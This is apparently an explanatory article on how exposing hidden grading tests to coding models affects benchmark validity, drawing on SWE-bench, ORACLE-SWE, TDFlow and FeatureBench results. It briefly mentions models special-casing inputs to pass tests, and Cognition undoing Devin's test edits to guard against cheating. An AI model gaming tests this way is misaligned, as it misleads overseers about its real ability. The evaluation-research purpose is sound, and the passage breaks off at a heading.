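# Do coding benchmark scores stay valid when the model can see the hidden tests?

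## What does a model see when it takes a coding benchmark?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with automatically marked answers. AI companies and researchers use benchmarks to compare language models and track their progress. The marking nearly always relies on tests, which are short programs that run the submitted code on chosen inputs and check the results. The main reason for using tests is that a problem has a great many correct solutions, so comparing an answer's text with one official solution rejects correct code (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*).

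The model usually reads a written task description and writes its code without seeing the grading tests, which decide whether the answer counts as correct. Grading tests are called "hidden tests" when the standard procedure withholds them. Some benchmarks include the grading tests in the prompt, and some experiments deliberately reveal them, so similar scores can come from models that were shown quite different information.

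### One task from start to finish

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), probably the best-known coding benchmark, sets its tasks in whole software projects. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers keep and discuss code. Each task is based on an issue, which is a user's bug report or request, and on the developers' pull request, or set of code changes, that resolved it.

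One of these issues concerns sympy, a library for algebra. A user found that its `kernS` function crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and posted the few lines that triggered the crash and the error message, which showed that the code used a variable before giving it a value. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024), which announced a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened, includes this task as an example of a good one.

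The model receives the text of the issue and all of sympy's code from before the repair. The evaluator withholds the reference solution, which is the code change the developers made, and the test they added in the same pull request. That test checks that `kernS` turns `(2*x)/(x-1)` into the expression `2*x/(x-1)`.

Jimenez and colleagues split each pull request by file path. Changes to files with a word such as "test" or "testing" in their path became the tests, and everything else became the reference solution. Because both came from the same pull request, a test can easily depend on choices that the developers made in the solution. Aware of this danger, Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose tests crashed on a missing name before the solution was applied, reasoning that naming is arbitrary and that even a human developer might have no way to guess the right name.

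They then ran each task's tests twice, once on the old code and once with the reference solution. Fail-to-pass tests, which failed the first time and passed the second, check that the answer fixes the problem. Pass-to-pass tests, which passed both times, check that the answer breaks nothing else. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test. The median task has one, along with 51 pass-to-pass tests.

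To grade an answer, the evaluator restores the old code, adds the developers' tests, applies the model's changes and runs the tests. The answer resolves the task only if every test of both kinds passes, and a test missing from the output counts as a failure. The resolve rate is the share of tasks that a system resolves. An answer can differ from the reference solution, which changes about 15 lines in the median task, as long as it passes the tests.

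OpenAI describes the tests as not shown to the agent, but the secrecy is narrower than that sounds. Pass-to-pass tests come mostly from the project's existing test suite, and that suite sits in the repository that the model receives. What the standard procedure really withholds is the new or changed test code. (The SWE-bench data also has a field called `hints_text`, which holds comments from the developers' discussion. It has no connection with showing tests to a model, and Jimenez and colleagues left it out of their experiments.)

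### From the repository to the context window

A model can use only what is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at one time. Whole projects rarely fit. The code in a SWE-bench task averages 438,000 lines, so something has to select the parts the model reads.

In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search to pick out likely files to show the model. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It resolved 4.8% when they gave it the files that the reference solution edits, and 5.9% when they cut those files down to the edited lines and their surroundings. Claude 2 was not shown the tests in any of these runs. Part of the gain may have come from shorter input, since Claude 2 did worse as the input grew, but being shown where the change belonged clearly helped. These scores are long out of date. By February 2026 the best result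 on the screened subset was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Current systems mostly do their own searching through a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and a loop in which to work. One widely used scaffold, SWE-agent, has a search tool, an editor and a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 23% with SWE-agent and 33.2% with a different scaffold, Agentless. A resolve rate therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold.

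The scaffold's instructions matter too. For its *SWE-bench Verified* results, the research group Epoch AI used a prompt that covers the issue, the repository, the tools and the amount of text the model may use, and includes an instruction not to modify the tests. Epoch AI added this instruction because the project's original tests do the grading, so a model that renamed a function and updated the old tests to match could fail even if its work was sensible.

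Hidden tests are grading tests that the standard procedure withholds from the model. They are in the context window when their text is part of what the model reads while it writes its answer. A test file on the disk does not count until the agent opens it or a tool prints its contents. The exposure can be planned, as when a researcher pastes the tests into the prompt to measure their effect, or accidental, as when an evaluator leaves them in a folder that the agent can search and the agent reads them.

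A model can also be exposed to a benchmark during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce original fixes or task text from SWE-bench Verified, sometimes when given little more than the task's identifier. The models had already learned this material, so an evaluator can't remove it by keeping it out of the context window.

### Levels of exposure

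There are several arrangements between giving a model only the description and letting it run every grading test. They appear here roughly in order of how much of the tests' content the model sees, which is not quite the same as how much that content helps. In the sympy task, for instance, the issue already contains the exact input that the new test uses, so a model that reads the test learns very little.

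**Description only.** This is SWE-bench in its standard form.

**Worked examples.** HumanEval, the benchmark that Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced in 2021, has 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The prompt gives the function's name and inputs, followed by a docstring, an explanatory note inside the code. One docstring asks for a list with every element increased by 1 and shows that `[1, 2, 3]` should give `[2, 3, 4]`. Some of these examples are also grading tests. For this reason, Chen, Zhang and colleagues removed the examples from the prompts in *CODET* (2022). Their method has a model write its own tests and use them to choose among its answers. With the examples back in the prompt, the method's score with OpenAI's code-davinci-002 rose from 65.8% to 74.8%, presumably because the model could copy real tests into its own set. Without the method, the model's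 single-attempt score rose only from 47.0% to 47.6%.

**Test content in prose.** An evaluator can tell the model what the tests contain without showing it any of them. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) adds written requirements based on the tests and, where relevant, the class and function names that the tests expect.

Visible tests are those that the model can read, and sometimes run, while it works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent one suite of visible tests and withholds a second suite for the same program. Tests that the evaluator keeps back in this way are called held-out tests.

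In Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), the model can read every test used to grade it. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark, which has 974 small Python problems. Each problem has a short description and three assertions, which are one-line checks that a given input produces a given output. The prompt contains the description, an instruction that the code should satisfy "these tests", and all three assertions, which are then used to grade the answer.

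Besides illustrating the task, the assertions can show the model what to name its function. One MBPP task is to write a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. The function's name, `check`, appears only in the assertions, and a correct function with another name would fail. When Austin and colleagues tried prompts without assertions, they supplied the name separately.

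A more recent benchmark, WebApp1K, omits the description. In *Tests as Prompt*, Cui (2025) gives the model two tests for a small web application and asks for code that passes them. For a page where readers comment on a blog post, the tests specify the text in the comment box, the label on the button, the address to which the page sends the comment, and the messages for success and failure. Cui models this on test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and treat them as the specification. The model answers in a single response and cannot run any code. The tasks were not trivial even with every grading test in the prompt. The 19 models that Cui tried solved between 6.8% and 95.2% of them at the first attempt.

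**The model can read and run all the grading tests.** In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks. In one experiment, they gave the agent the names of the fail-to-pass tests, their full source code and the command to run them. They also placed the tests in the repository, so the agent could try a change, read the errors and revise, within a limit of 120 steps. *Commit0* (2024) describes a benchmark with a similar loop, in which agents write entire software libraries and can run the unit tests any number of times. Running the tests, unlike only reading them, shows the agent where its code fails and lets it check before submitting whether its answer will pass.

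### Three worries about visible tests

Validity is how well the evidence supports what someone concludes from a score. A resolve rate might be good evidence that a model can write code to a precise specification but poor evidence that it can work out what a vague bug report requires.

One worry is that the tests reveal design details that other developers could reasonably have chosen differently, such as a function name, a file path or the exact wording of a message. Another is that models will write code only to satisfy the tests. For example, a version of `kernS` with a special case for the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` could pass the new check and still crash on similar input. A third is that comparisons between systems shift, either because only one system saw the tests or because both saw them and one made better use of them.

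## What does a test file reveal about the intended implementation?

Django 16560, a task in SWE-bench Verified, lets readers compare an issue with its hidden tests line by line. In an appendix to *ORACLE-SWE*, Li and colleagues print three of the task's eight fail-to-pass tests and the command that runs all eight.

Django is a Python framework for building websites that store their data in a database. Developers can attach constraints to a type of record, such as requiring a product's price to be higher than its discounted price. When a record breaks a constraint, Django raises a `ValidationError`. This exception includes a message for people to read and can also include a code, a short label that the program can check.

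### The issue beside the tests

In the February 2023 issue *Allow to customize the code attribute of ValidationError raised by BaseConstraint.validate*, xafer pointed out that users could choose the error's message but not its code. To change the code, they had to write a subclass that caught the exception and raised it again. xafer proposed a new parameter for `BaseConstraint`, the class on which Django builds its other constraints, but mistakenly called it `violation_error_message`, a name Django already used for the message. The name `violation_error_code` first appears in a reply by Mariusz Felisiak, a Django developer. The standard task description leaves out such replies, so a model given only the description does not see the name.

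The shortest printed test creates a constraint with `BaseConstraint(name="base_name", violation_error_code="custom_code")` and checks that the new object's `violation_error_code` is `custom_code`. To pass, an implementation must use the name `violation_error_code` for both the keyword argument (a named input to the call) and the attribute (a named value stored on the object).

A test of `CheckConstraint`, the class for rules like the one about prices, checks that two constraints with the same code are equal and that a constraint with a code does not equal an otherwise identical one without a code. The last printed test sets a custom message and code on a `UniqueConstraint`, which forbids duplicates. It then validates a second product with the same name as the first and checks that the exception has that message and code.

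The appendix gives only the names of the other five tests, but we can still infer some of the intended behavior from them. Two are called `test_repr_with_violation_error_code`. Python's `repr` produces the text used to display an object, so that text evidently has to include the error code. Another is called `test_deconstruction`. Django's `deconstruct` method returns the arguments needed to rebuild a constraint, which presumably must now include the error code too.

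### Design, behaviour and location

Besides design details, the tests add two kinds of information to the issue: required behaviour, which is what any correct answer has to do whatever its design, and location, which is where in the project the change belongs.

| What the tests add | Kind | Could a careful developer have inferred it? |
|---|---|---|
| The keyword argument `violation_error_code` | Design detail | Probably, from the existing `violation_error_message` |
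| An attribute with the same name | Design detail | Yes, once the keyword is known |
| The exception carries the chosen code | Required behaviour | Yes, the issue asks for it |
| A constraint with a code differs from one without | Required behaviour | Yes, from how the code compares messages |
| `deconstruct` keeps the code | Required behaviour | Yes, from how it treats messages |
| The code appears in the printed form | Required behaviour, in a format that is a design detail | Only in part |
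| `BaseConstraint`, `CheckConstraint` and `UniqueConstraint` need changes | Location | Yes, from the issue and a text search |

The tests import two of the classes from `django.db.models.constraints`, which identifies the file that contains them. This helped little in this task because the issue already mentions `BaseConstraint`, and a search for that name leads to the same file.

A developer could also infer most of the required behaviour from the surrounding code. In a version of Django without the new feature, *constraints.py* accepts `violation_error_message` as a keyword argument and stores it under the same name. It includes the message when comparing constraints, and `deconstruct` keeps any message that differs from the default. Adding the error code wherever the message is used would implement most of the feature.

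When Django's own developers introduced a custom error message for constraints, they forgot to include it in comparisons and in `deconstruct`. Felisiak (2022) reported the omission in *BaseConstraint.deconstruct() and __eq__ operators don't take violation_error_message into account* as a bug serious enough to block a release. The repository implies that equality checks should include the message, but the task description never states it. A model that can see the tests is much less likely to miss this requirement.

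The printed form is harder to infer. Django's developers added the message to the printed form on 23 February 2023, less than seven hours before they merged the new code parameter. Anyone who started from an older copy of the project would have had no precedent to follow. The format is also a matter of taste. Later versions of Django put the code after the constraint's name and before any custom message. A test that compares the whole text would reject an equally useful format that put the message before the code.

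`violation_error_code` is a natural choice for the keyword because it matches `violation_error_message`. The project's existing tests also suggest it. One in *tests.py*, a copy of Django's test file kept by the Linux distribution Debian, passes `violation_error_message` to `BaseConstraint`. But `error_code` would also be reasonable, as would `code`, which `ValidationError` itself uses. An answer with either name could do everything xafer asked for and still fail all three printed tests, which would be a false failure (a correct answer that the grading tests reject).

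New features are especially prone to this problem because they often need new names, while a bug fix can often keep every existing name, as the sympy repair did. Li and colleagues classed 72 of the 459 SWE-bench Verified tasks they used as new features and 347 as bug fixes. Among their SWE-Bench Pro tasks, new features made up 34% of those in Python and 43% of those in Go.

### What the tests leave open

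Tests usually leave the algorithm open. A test that checks whether a function returns a list in order will pass with any correct sorting method. Tests mostly leave the internal structure open too. In Django, the other classes pass the new code up to `BaseConstraint`, which stores it, but an answer in which each class stored its own copy could pass the same tests.

The tests also leave some behaviour unspecified. The printed `CheckConstraint` test never compares two constraints with different codes, so a faulty comparison that checked only whether a code was present would pass. None of the eight tests covers `ExclusionConstraint`, another Django class that also accepts a custom code today. A model that treated the tests as the full specification could leave that class out and still pass.

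Another gap, which caused years of discussion, involves a `UniqueConstraint` that only lists the fields whose combination must be unique, with no further condition. Django used its standard error for these constraints to stay compatible with older code, and it ignored a custom error code even after the new parameter was added. The issue is about errors raised by constraints in general, so a developer could reasonably have expected the custom error code to work here too. Morsink later reported in *UniqueConstraint message does not use violation_error_message* that Django unexpectedly ignored custom messages for these constraints as well, although Django had documented this behavior.

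Django's developers changed this in *Fixed #35103*, which took effect in version 5.2. Even then, a custom code for this type of constraint worked only with a custom message. Schilling has since asked Django, in *Allow customizing ValidationError code in UniqueConstraint*, to let users customize the code as well. The reference solution was one defensible reading of the request, and the developers later moved away from it.

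Occasionally a test exposes internal structure. If it imports a private helper, a function meant only for use inside the project, the answer must contain a helper with that name in the same place. OpenAI found that tests for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function not named in the issue. A test may also use a mock, a stand-in that replaces part of the program and records how other code calls it. If the test requires exactly one call to a mocked function, it reveals which function the developers' solution calls and how often. The Django tests also import Python's mock library, but the printed ones use it only for a special value that equals everything, which reveals no internal call.

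The `UniqueConstraint` test restricts the design in a subtler way. It sets the message and code on an existing constraint, so the solution has to look up the code during validation. A solution that prepared the exception when the program created the constraint would fail. The developers probably introduced this requirement by accident when they wrote the test. The constraint belongs to a product type that other tests share, and a day after the merge the developers committed a fix to stop the constraint tests from interfering with one another.

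### How much is a name worth?

Information theory lets us measure, in bits, how much a test reveals. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose eight names for the new keyword are equally plausible and the tests accept only one. A model that has to guess will be right one time in eight, so a test that reveals the name supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits. More generally, if the model would have made the required choice with probability *p* without seeing the test, the test supplies −log₂ *p* bits.

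The result depends heavily on what the model could already infer. The test would supply one bit if the existing parameter gave the model a 50% chance of choosing `violation_error_code`, but only 0.15 bits if that chance were 90%. An evaluator could estimate the probability by having the model attempt the task many times without the tests and counting how often it chose that name.

Bits from independent choices add up. If the printed form also had four equally plausible formats, the test would supply two more bits, for a total of five, and the chance of guessing both name and format would drop to 1 in 32. The attribute's name adds almost nothing, because a developer who knows the keyword would nearly always give the attribute the same name.

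The measure reflects how hard something was to guess, which can be very different from how much it affects the score. One wrong name fails the whole Django task, even if the model was choosing between two good candidates. The name of the test product, `p1`, would be hard to guess, but no legitimate solution needs it.

### Reading the tests and running them

Reading the test file gives the model all of this information before it writes any code. Running the tests adds an error message after every attempt. If an agent ran the shortest Django test on the original code, Python would report an unexpected keyword argument called `violation_error_code`. The `UniqueConstraint` test would reach its last line, because Python lets a program add a new attribute to an existing object and the custom message already works. It would fail there because the exception's code is `None` instead of `custom_code`.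 An agent could work out the missing name and the missing behaviour from those two errors without opening the test file.

Running the tests also catches the model's own mistakes. Suppose it reads the tests, interprets them correctly and adds the code to `CheckConstraint`, but misses one of the places where `UniqueConstraint` raises the exception. Rereading the tests might not reveal the omission, but a failed run would show which class to check.

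Error messages are less helpful for finding the faulty code. Python can print a stack trace, the chain of function calls that led to an error. When Li and colleagues ran the fail-to-pass tests on the unrepaired projects, they got a stack trace that reached the project's own code in only 159 of the 459 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Many of the other failures happened inside the test, at the line that compares the actual and expected results. Such an error shows that the result is wrong but not which part of the project produced it.

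None of the 211 Go tasks gave a usable trace, because their tests mostly failed at the build stage, before they could run. This is probably because Go compiles the tests and the code together, and compilation fails if a test refers to a function that does not exist yet. A single wrong name then keeps every test in the group from running, including those that check unrelated behaviour.

Li and colleagues also found that agents with access to the tests resolved more tasks, and in fewer steps. On average, they read 4.4 files per task instead of 8.0, made 6.2 edits instead of 8.8, and ran 4.7 test commands instead of 11.5. The average cost of running GPT-5 on a SWE-bench Verified task fell from 35 cents to 17 cents.

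In separate runs, Li and colleagues told agents which lines to edit but gave them no tests. These agents read 4.0 files per task, hardly fewer than the agents with tests, which suggests that tests are a good guide to where to edit even though they don't specify the lines. But the agents told which lines to edit made 9.3 edits, slightly more than agents given no help. Knowing where to edit apparently did little to help them decide what to write, whereas the tests helped with both.

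Part of the drop in test commands reflects the prompt, which told agents with visible tests that they need not write their own and should skip the project's existing tests. The drop in files read is harder to explain this way, because the same prompt advised agents to start by finding and reading the relevant code. The agents could both read and run the visible tests, so these counts cannot show how much reading and running each contributed.

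## How much do scores rise when the tests are shown?

Researchers measure how much visible tests help by running the same system on the same tasks in two ways. In an unhinted run, the model gets only the task description and the code. In a hinted run, it also gets the grading tests, or details taken from them. The hint gain is the hinted score minus the unhinted score. Published hint gains range from slightly below zero to 50 percentage points and depend heavily on the conditions of the runs.

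### The largest comparison

*ORACLE-SWE*, by Li and colleagues, is the broadest experiment. It tested which kinds of information help a coding agent most. The researchers extracted the fail-to-pass tests and four other kinds of information from each task, then gave them to SWE-agent one kind at a time. The agent could run the tests as well as read them.

Li and colleagues used 459 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 353 from SWE-bench Live (a newer benchmark of the same type) and 431 from SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted all of these. GPT-4o also attempted the Verified tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted tasks from the two newer benchmarks, Live and Pro. The table shows the share of tasks the agents resolved, averaged over three runs of each condition. Refactoring means reorganizing code without changing what it does.

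| Information supplied | Bug fixes | New features | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 13.3% | 28.4% |
| Regression tests: names of the pass-to-pass tests and the command to run them | 29.2% | 15.6% | 29.9% |
| Edit location: the code that the reference solution changes | 37.1% | 21.6% | 39.0% |
| API usage: function calls that the reference solution adds or changes | 37.7% | 21.2% | 50.0% |
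| Execution context: the chain of calls leading to the code that needs changing | 39.8% | 22.6% | 40.9% |
| Fail-to-pass tests | 67.3% | 59.5% | 70.4% |

Showing the fail-to-pass tests raised the score from about 21% to about 66%, weighted by the number of tasks of each type. No other kind of information raised it nearly as much. Regression tests helped least, probably because most of them were already in the repository.

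Showing the tests raised scores by 46.2 points on new features, 44.1 on bug fixes and 42.0 on refactoring. New features might be expected to lead by more, since their tests so often require new names. Their lead looks larger as a ratio, because their score started so low that it more than quadrupled.

Agents given two kinds of information also scored higher when one of them was the fail-to-pass tests. An agent told which lines to change and which functions to call, for example, did worse than one that could check its work against the real tests. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o resolved 44.0% of tasks with the best pair that excluded the tests and 58.9% with the worst pair that included them. On the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 resolved 48.2% and 56.8%, respectively.

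When Li and colleagues supplied all five kinds of information at once, the models solved at least 97% of the tasks in each of the four combinations of model and benchmark tested. The models could therefore solve most of the tasks they had failed with the tests alone when they saw more of the answer.

### What the 44 points depend on

The averages combine benchmarks of very different difficulty. GPT-5 resolves over 70% of SWE-bench Verified without help, far above the table's scores without hints. With execution context, it resolved 85.2% of the Verified tasks but only 31.7% of the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. A high starting score also limits the gain from hints, since a model that starts above 70% can't gain more than 30 points.

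Memorized solutions, which OpenAI found in several recent models, further limit how much hints can raise scores. A model that has memorized a fix may be able to solve the task without seeing the tests, which raises its score without hints and leaves less room for improvement. Li and colleagues included the older GPT-4o partly because earlier research had found less evidence of such memorization in it. Its lower starting score also left more room for the hints to show an effect.

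The researchers removed tasks whose reference solution failed the tests, and tasks whose fail-to-pass tests could not run separately from the rest. This cut SWE-bench Verified from 500 tasks to 459. Because the hinted and unhinted runs used the same remaining tasks, the filtering does not bias the gain for those tasks. But with fewer tasks, the scores aren't directly comparable with published results on the full benchmark.

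The prompt may matter more. It told the agent that a colleague had written "the correct reproduction tests" and that it must pass all of them before submitting. Li and colleagues wanted the agent to trust the supplied information fully, so that its behavior would vary less from run to run. But the prompt also gave the agent a clear rule for when to stop. An agent that found the tests by accident might doubt them, or submit its work before they all passed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts could change the measured gains somewhat, and that they could not afford to repeat the whole study to find out.

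The result does not seem to depend much on SWE-agent. When Li and colleagues repeated the single-hint experiments on SWE-bench Live with Claude Code, a more elaborate scaffold, each gain changed by less than two points.

### The developers' tests and the system's own

In *TDFlow*, Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse their system did when it had to write its own tests instead of seeing the hidden ones. TDFlow divides the work among several agents. One agent reads the failing tests and the repository and proposes a change. The system then runs the tests, and for each test that still fails, another agent steps through the code with a debugger and writes a report. The first agent uses these reports to propose a new change, for up to ten rounds.

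On SWE-bench Verified, TDFlow scored 94.3% with the developers' hidden tests and 68.0% with tests it wrote from the issue, a hint gain of 26.3 points. In their introduction, Han and colleagues give the lower score as 69.8%, which would make the gain 24.5 points. They don't explain the discrepancy.

GPT-5 wrote the code in both conditions, but Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet wrote TDFlow's own tests. The lower score therefore depends partly on how well Claude's tests captured the issues, and a better test writer might have narrowed the gap without seeing the hidden tests.

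Poor tests also hurt TDFlow unusually badly, because it can't revise them once it has started on the code. Han and colleagues consider this the main reason it trails other leading systems when it writes its own tests. Its 68.0% is thus a rather weak score for GPT-5 without the hidden tests, and the gain from showing them would be smaller if measured against a stronger ordinary agent.

TDFlow needs to run and debug every test individually, and Han and colleagues could not get it to work on 45 of the 500 tasks. They appear to have left these tasks out of the hinted score but not the unhinted one. The hinted score of 94.3% matches 429 of 455 tasks, the unhinted score of 68.0% matches 340 of 500, and neither matches a whole number of tasks out of the other total. If the 45 tasks all counted as failures, the hinted score would be 85.8% and the gain 17.8 points. Those figures are probably too low,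 since TDFlow might well have solved most of the 45 if the tests had run.

The scaffold affected how much GPT-5 benefited from the developers' tests. Without the debugging agent, TDFlow's score with those tests fell from 94.3% to 87.2%. TDFlow also spent less when it had the developers' tests, averaging $1.01 per task compared with $4.12 when it wrote its own. Of that $4.12, $2.83 went on trying to pass the tests. Han and colleagues attribute this spending to generated tests that did not really reproduce the problem.

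### Rebuilding whole features

The largest gain is on much bigger tasks. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes working features from Python projects and asks agents to rebuild them. In the version where the agent works inside the existing project, the reference solution averages 790 lines and the task description is about 4,800 words long. The description gives the exact names, inputs and outputs of the functions the tests call.

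With the tests visible, Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from solving 3 of 30 tasks (10.0%) to 18 (60.0%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex went from 6 (20.0%) to 19 (63.3%). These increases are too big to be chance, but their exact size is uncertain. With only 30 tasks, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 17 points in either direction.

Since the descriptions already contained the function names, the tests must have supplied something else. When Zhou and colleagues removed the names and other interface details from the descriptions, without showing any tests, Gemini solved two fewer tasks and GPT-5.1-Codex one fewer. Those differences are too small to support much of a conclusion about the value of interface details, but they are far smaller than the 13 to 15 extra tasks that each model solved with the tests.

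A better clue is that GPT-5.1-Codex, without seeing the tests, passed about 60% of the individual fail-to-pass checks but fully solved only 20% of the tasks. A task averages about 63 such checks, and an agent must pass all of them to solve it. An agent that can run the tests can see which checks still fail and fix those parts. Agents in this benchmark can run code, so they presumably did this, although Zhou and colleagues do not separate the effect of reading the tests from that of running them.

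In both *FeatureBench* and *ORACLE-SWE*, showing the tests turned slightly more than half of the failures into successes. The similarity may be a coincidence, given how different the tasks and prompts were. But it suggests that much of the difference between gains of 26 and 50 points comes from how many tasks a system failed before it could see the tests.

### Earlier models, which could only read the tests

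The first experiments found much smaller effects. *CODET* (Chen et al., 2022) tested three of OpenAI's Codex models on the HumanEval problems with and without the worked examples in the docstrings, and reported pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

The examples hardly helped on the first attempt. Pass@1 fell from 33.5% to 31.7% (three problems) for code-cushman-001 and from 39.0% to 34.8% (seven problems) for code-davinci-001, while code-davinci-002 solved one more problem. With more attempts, the examples did help. For code-davinci-001, pass@10 rose from 60.6% to 63.0% and pass@100 from 84.1% to 87.2%.

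Chen and colleagues suggest that the Codex models had not fully understood the examples. The way they produced the answers may also have played a part, because they took the model's single most likely answer for pass@1 but drew answers with a good deal of randomness for the other two measures. The examples were only a few of the grading tests, and the models could not run them.

GPT-4 made better use of similar information. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) reports that adding one of the benchmark's tests to the prompt raised GPT-4's score on MBPP from 67.13% to 78.26%, and that its scores on HumanEval also rose. Even with all the available tests in the prompt, GPT-4 sometimes wrote code that failed them.

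WebApp1K offers more evidence that models can overlook tests they have been given. Cui never ran the tasks without the tests, so the hint gain can't be calculated, but Cui did merge pairs of tasks so that each prompt had four tests instead of two. The first-attempt score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 95.2% to 65.2%. The model now had to get two features right at once, but if its chances on the two were independent, it should still have scored about 91%. In one case, it solved both tasks separately but ignored the last of the four tests when the tasks were merged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 88.1% to 75%, close to the 78% that independence would predict, so the longer prompt seems to have caused it little trouble.

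Cui also edited the tests to fit the code that seven weaker models had written, changing details such as the text a test looked for on the page or the version of the React web framework it used. The score of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 30.2% to 88.5%. The prompts never stated which React version to use, so a model could get that wrong without overlooking anything. But they did contain the text that the tests looked for, and all the models sometimes failed to match it. Because Cui changed the tests after seeing the answers, the higher figure can't be treated as a score without hints, but it does show how often a weak model's working code failed only because of such details.

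### Devin's test-driven run

In Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), the company's agent, Devin, resolved 79 of 570 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks (13.86%) when it had only the issue and the repository. In a setting the company called "test-driven development", Devin also received the final tests and resolved 23% of 100 sampled tasks.

The difference is about nine points, but that estimate is uncertain. The two scores come from samples of different sizes, and Cognition did not report how Devin did on the same 100 tasks without the tests. If the samples were independent, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 18 points. Cognition called the result with the tests shown "incomparable" with other SWE-bench scores because the agent had seen the real tests. To guard against one easy form of cheating, Cognition undid any changes Devin made to the tests before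 grading.

The tests helped Devin in different ways on two of the tasks it solved only with them. In Django 13321, Devin added a line to print debugging information, ran the new test to trigger it, and worked out the fix from the output. In Django 16983, the test required an exact error message. Cognition concluded that nobody could pass without already knowing the wording, and therefore that no system could get a perfect score on SWE-bench without the tests.

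### Models of 2026

All the large gains so far were measured on models from 2025 or earlier. No published experiment appears to have compared how the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, score with and without seeing the fail-to-pass tests.

The closest evidence is a side experiment in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026). The paper's benchmark gives agents 20 consecutive requests to change the same software project. In the side experiment, the agent received a new request on a codebase where all the earlier work was correct. The repository included the developers' tests for the earlier requests in one version but not in the other. The fail-to-pass tests for the new request stayed hidden in both versions.

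GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 had success rates 4 to 5 points higher when they had the earlier tests. Cuadron and Gupta say this is because agents could use the tests to detect when they had broken something that already worked, and because the tests revealed names and conventions that were needed for the new request but missing from it. SWE-bench repositories normally include the project's existing tests, so SWE-bench scores without hints probably already include a similar benefit.

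The gain is small partly because the two models already completed between 93% and 95% of the requests with the earlier tests hidden. The requests were also very informative, because Claude Opus 4.8 had written them from the hidden tests and was told to name the functions that those tests use. Cuadron and Gupta also ran Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in both versions, but technical differences between the runs made their gains impossible to interpret. They ran GPT-6 Astra only with the tests hidden.

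*InfraDev* (2026) reports a more striking result for newer models, although its prompts describe interfaces in prose rather than showing the tests. The benchmark's tasks involve software for training and running large AI models, and its prompts specify the interfaces that an answer must provide. On tasks from Megatron-LM, a library for training language models, the highest score with these prompts was 52.6%. When given the developers' original descriptions instead, GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved none of the tasks.

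This effect is much larger than the one or two tasks lost when Zhou and colleagues removed interface details. But their agents kept the rest of a very long description, whereas the *InfraDev* agents lost the whole rewritten prompt. The *InfraDev* scores also include the researchers' extra hidden tests, some of which may check behavior that the original descriptions never mentioned. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference comes from interface names alone. But even GPT-6 Sol, despite its greater ability, could not fill in what the original descriptions left out.

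## Are scores more valid when the tests are withheld?

Withholding the tests keeps the model from seeing them, but its solution must still match whatever design details the developers wrote into them. Correct solutions that don't match those details fail, which lowers the score and makes it partly a measure of guessing. Hiding the tests therefore makes the score more valid only when the model can learn what they require from the description, the code or another permitted source.

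### A working answer that fails

Pylint 4551, a task in SWE-bench Verified, is OpenAI's main example of a false failure. Pylint includes a tool called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's classes. According to the issue behind the task, pyreverse ignores type hints, the labels in Python code for the kind of value a variable holds. The user who reported the issue gives a short class in which the input `a` is labelled as text, and asks for the diagram to show `a : String`.

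The developers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, which their test file imports by name from `pylint/pyreverse/utils.py`. The issue never mentions this function. A model could read the type hints correctly inside an existing function, or in a new one called `read_type_hint`, and pyreverse would then draw what the user wanted. But Python would stop with an error at the import line, before any test in the file could check the diagram. A model that could see the test file would need only that line to learn which name to use and where to define it.

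The task got past both Jimenez and colleagues' filter for missing names and OpenAI's screening for SWE-bench Verified, in which three developers reviewed each task.

Benchmark builders usually check their tests by running them on the reference solution, but this can't reveal whether the tests require details missing from the instructions. *SETA* (2026), which describes a way to generate practice tasks for agents, includes a case where an AI agent wrote both the solution and the tests. The task was to write a script that archives a folder of projects and produces a report. The instructions described the report in ordinary language, but the tests required four exact strings that the instructions never gave. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempted the task five times and failed the same two tests each time. The reference solution passed because it used the same four strings as the tests. Asking the agent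 that wrote the task to check its instructions for ambiguity didn't help, because it took its own conventions for granted.

A benchmark can keep its tests secret while still stating its requirements. *Relic* (2026) gives the example of a program that must read JSON and CSV files. An evaluator can fairly test it on a JSON file that the model has never seen. But a test adds an unstated requirement if it also requires support for YAML, a third format, or if it accepts only one exact error message when the description merely asks for an error to be logged.

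Tests can also require whole fixes that the task description leaves out. Sympy 18199 comes from a pull request that fixed three problems in `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves a type of equation in number theory. The task description covers only one of the three, but the tests check all of them. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

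### OpenAI's two audits

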